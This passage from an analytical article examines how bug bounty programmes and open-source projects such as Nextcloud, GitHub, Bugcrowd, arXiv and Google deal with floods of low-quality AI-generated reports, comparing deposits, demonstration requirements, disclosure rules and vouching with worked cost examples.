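| No payment | At curl, reports fell, then doubled and improved, but AI tools changed too | Professionals who live on bounties | Some want credit or training data, not money |
| Deposit or fee | None known | People without spare money or a cryptocurrency wallet | Pay, if the prize is large enough |
| Mandatory demonstration | None known | People who can spot a flaw but not exploit it | Invent screenshots or output |
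| Disclosure of AI use | None known | Honest AI users, if reviewers penalise them | Stay silent |
| Vouching | None known | Newcomers without contacts | Earn trust and then abuse it |
| arXiv endorsement | Total submissions still hit a record two months later | Researchers without academic contacts | Find a lenient endorser |
| Suspended intake | Stops sound and unsound reports alike | Everyone | Use another programme |

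### Nextcloud's three attempts

Nextcloud, which makes open-source software for storing and sharing files, has published its rules for reporting security flaws on HackerOne since 2019. It has tightened them while paying up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. In October 2025 it began asking reporters to disclose how they had used language models and to validate their findings by hand. On 23 March 2026 it added that it would accept only issues that reporters had reproduced themselves, with screenshots as proof.

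Nextcloud stopped paying for reports on 21 April. Its notice first described the paid programme as discontinued, but a day later Nextcloud called the change a temporary suspension until it had a reliable way to filter out low-effort reports. The first two rules evidently had not reduced the work enough, although the second had only a four-week trial. The rule history contains no report counts, so we can't tell from it whether either rule had some effect.

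Programmes can also stop paying because they receive too many real findings. TYPO3, a system for managing websites, stopped paying for flaws in extensions in May 2026 and ended its public bounty in September. It says that the year's bounty budget was exhausted, that many findings were of low to medium severity, and that several people had reported the same issues. A programme that pays only for valid reports doesn't exhaust its budget on slop. The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme for open-source projects in general, stopped taking submissions in late March, according to heise's *Due to AI*, but the reason is less clear. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) points out that HackerOne's statement could refer to slop or to good reports of more flaws than anyone could fix.

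When the volume of good reports is the problem, ending payment for reports reduces the load partly by discouraging some of the good ones. Stenberg conceded in *Death by a thousand slops* that ending payment would put off some highly skilled professionals.

GitHub still pays for reports, but now pays uninvited researchers less. According to GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026), public rates since 27 July run from $250 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Invited researchers get $1,000 to $30,000 or more, and faster replies. A researcher can qualify for an invitation with one critical finding, two high-severity ones, four medium or seven low. This gives good reporters a reason to build a record but does little to deter guesswork, because a generated report that costs $1 to produce would still earn $25 on average at the error rate in the earlier bounty example.

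### Deposits and fees

A deposit changes that calculation because it makes failure expensive. If a report costs $1 to write, has a probability q of winning a prize P and otherwise forfeits a deposit D, the sender's average gain is

qP − (1 − q)D − 1,

which is positive only when q is greater than (D + 1) ÷ (P + D).

| Prize | Smallest chance worth sending, no deposit | $25 deposit | $100 deposit |
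|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 5% | 17% |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

Cohen suggests a $100 entry fee, which would stop nearly all guessing when the prize is $500. With a $10,000 prize, however, a guess with a 1% chance of winning would still break even. The fee could also deter honest people who are unsure whether a bug is a vulnerability, so Cohen wants generous refunds for earnest mistakes.

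Platforms differ on when reporters lose their deposits. According to Code4rena's *Bounties*, reporters pay 25 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and lose it if the report is invalid. According to Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, reporters whose reports are rejected get their deposits back, except in cases of clearly low-effort or AI-generated submissions, deliberately exaggerated severity or repeated abuse. Cantina's staff therefore have to distinguish honest mistakes from lazy ones, largely by how the report looks. If they recognise only one lazy report in five, a $100 deposit deters lazy reporters about as well as a $20 deposit that they always lose.

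Cohen also acknowledges that swindlers could set up bounties for worthless projects and keep the fees. Ethereum's bounty programme, which covers the software behind the cryptocurrency, avoids this by having reporters destroy the fee in a "burn transaction" instead of paying it to the programme. Nobody gets a refund, even for a real finding.

Some senders would not mind paying. Queues at Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, grew by more than 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd traced some of the reports to security firms that apparently sent thin reports from several accounts each and used the verdicts to train their AI systems. Such a firm may consider $25 a reasonable price for a verdict.

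Bugcrowd now requires an identity check after ten invalid reports, and reviews accounts that send ten invalid reports in a row. If 15% of a person's reports are valid, any ten consecutive reports have a 20% chance of all being invalid, so the review will catch some people who are no worse than average in the worked queue. A firm with many accounts can avoid both checks by abandoning each account after nine invalid reports.

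### Demonstrations and disclosure

GitHub now treats a report as incomplete if it claims that a flaw could cause harm but doesn't demonstrate it. This requires little extra work from someone who has already built an exploit. However, a commenter on Cohen's post, describing a security competition with hundreds of reports, warned that chatbots often supply Python simulations that are hard to follow or refute. Requiring a demonstration can therefore give reviewers more to read.

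Maintainers tend to favor disclosure of AI use. In a survey by CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, over half of respondents wanted contributors to always disclose AI assistance, and another 20% wanted disclosure in specific cases. Contributors don't always provide it. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, in which about one in five contributors said they never mention AI.

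About a third of the projects in that survey have a formal policy that allows AI-assisted work, and a tenth ban it. Respondents estimated that a quarter of the code changes they receive are "low quality or AI-generated". In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was nearly a third. These estimates are impressions, and the category combines bad code with good code that a model wrote.

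Even so, the estimate suggests that rules designed for security reports may be too harsh for code changes. If 25 of 100 code changes are bad, the signal from the worked queue would flag 20 of them, along with 7.5 good changes. Rejecting every flagged change would lose those 7.5, compared with 1.5 sound reports in the security queue.

### Vouching and endorsement

Maintainers without formal rules often rely on people they know. Vouch, a tool by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, automates this. Nobody can contribute code until an existing contributor vouches for them, and contributors can denounce people to block them (Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). Projects can pool their lists (It's FOSS, *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*), so a newcomer may need only one introduction.

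Pooling also spreads mistakes. Many projects would probably have vouched for Jia Tan in 2023, before the XZ backdoor. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, rosslazer describes a score that gives more weight to vouches from projects with many GitHub stars, and a plan to use it to approve contributors automatically. People can buy stars, so someone could set up a project, make it look popular and vouch for anyone who pays.

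The endorsement rule that arXiv adopted for first-time submitters in January 2026 works similarly. Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, describes it as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026). According to *Math Endorsement*, authors in mathematics can get endorsed automatically if they have both an institutional email address and a claimed paper that a co-author submitted.

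Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that arXiv's monthly submissions first exceeded 30,000 in March. This does not show that the endorsement rule failed, because the rule applies only to newcomers and the total might have been higher without it. A better test would compare the share of fraudulent papers among first-time submitters before and after January.

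It is also hard to measure how much the rule harms outsiders. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes objecting to the requirement, disclosing a disability and asking for an accommodation. By this account, arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. One complaint is not enough to estimate how many sound papers the rule keeps out.

### Google closes the inbox

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty, which covers software such as the Go programming language and Angular, a toolkit for building websites. Google said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

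Researchers can still use other Google programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for fixes makes sense when maintainers lack the time to write them, although a model can produce a plausible but wrong patch as easily as it can produce such a report.

An inbox can be worth keeping open even when the vast majority of reports are invalid. In the worked example, 85% of the queue is invalid, yet a good signal lets reviewers find nearly all the sound reports in 40 checks. By the decision rule, closing the inbox makes sense when even the most promising reports aren't worth opening. That may be true for Google, which can search its own code with its own models and may find many of the same flaws. Volunteers who can't afford to do that have more to lose by refusing reports.

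A cap on open reports is less drastic. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Apple had introduced one by August, raising concerns that the cap would delay credible findings.

### Should newcomers have to wait?

The strain on reviewers is one argument for refusing work from unknown contributors. In the Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work. More respondents said that newcomers now need extra mentoring than said they need less. The mentors are usually the same people who review the code, so if they quit, nobody will check anyone's work.

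The opposing argument is that a researcher's lack of a record is a poor guide to whether their report is wrong. Ross McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, says in Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* that bad reports also come from seasoned researchers who are "sometimes getting led on by the agents". Bad reports can also be concentrated among a few people. When HackerOne introduced its Signal thresholds, 28% of reports on the platform were inapplicable or spam, and a tenth of its researchers had sent half of those, according to HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. Those figures predate the surge in AI-generated reports, but they support restricting people who have sent bad reports rather than everyone without a record.

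Suppose that in the worked queue, known reporters send 40 of the 100 reports, including 9 sound ones, and newcomers send 60, including 6 sound ones. If a maintainer has no other signal and checks only known reporters, they find 9 sound reports, three more than by chance, but miss all 6 from newcomers. Setting aside ten of the 40 checks for randomly chosen newcomers lowers the total to 7.75 on average, but it also finds about one newcomer a month with a sound report. Whether that justifies finding 1.25 fewer sound reports depends largely on what those newcomers send later, which maintainers never learn if they check only known reporters. Under the Node.js threshold, newcomers have to contact the security team on Slack, while GitHub allows them up to four trial reports.

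Duplicate findings somewhat weaken the case for openness to reporters without a track record. If five people using the same AI tool report the same flaw, as TYPO3's experience suggests some do, a maintainer loses little by ignoring the one without a record. But if only one stranger has noticed a flaw, ignoring that person means missing it, and a maintainer can't tell which reports describe such flaws without reading them.
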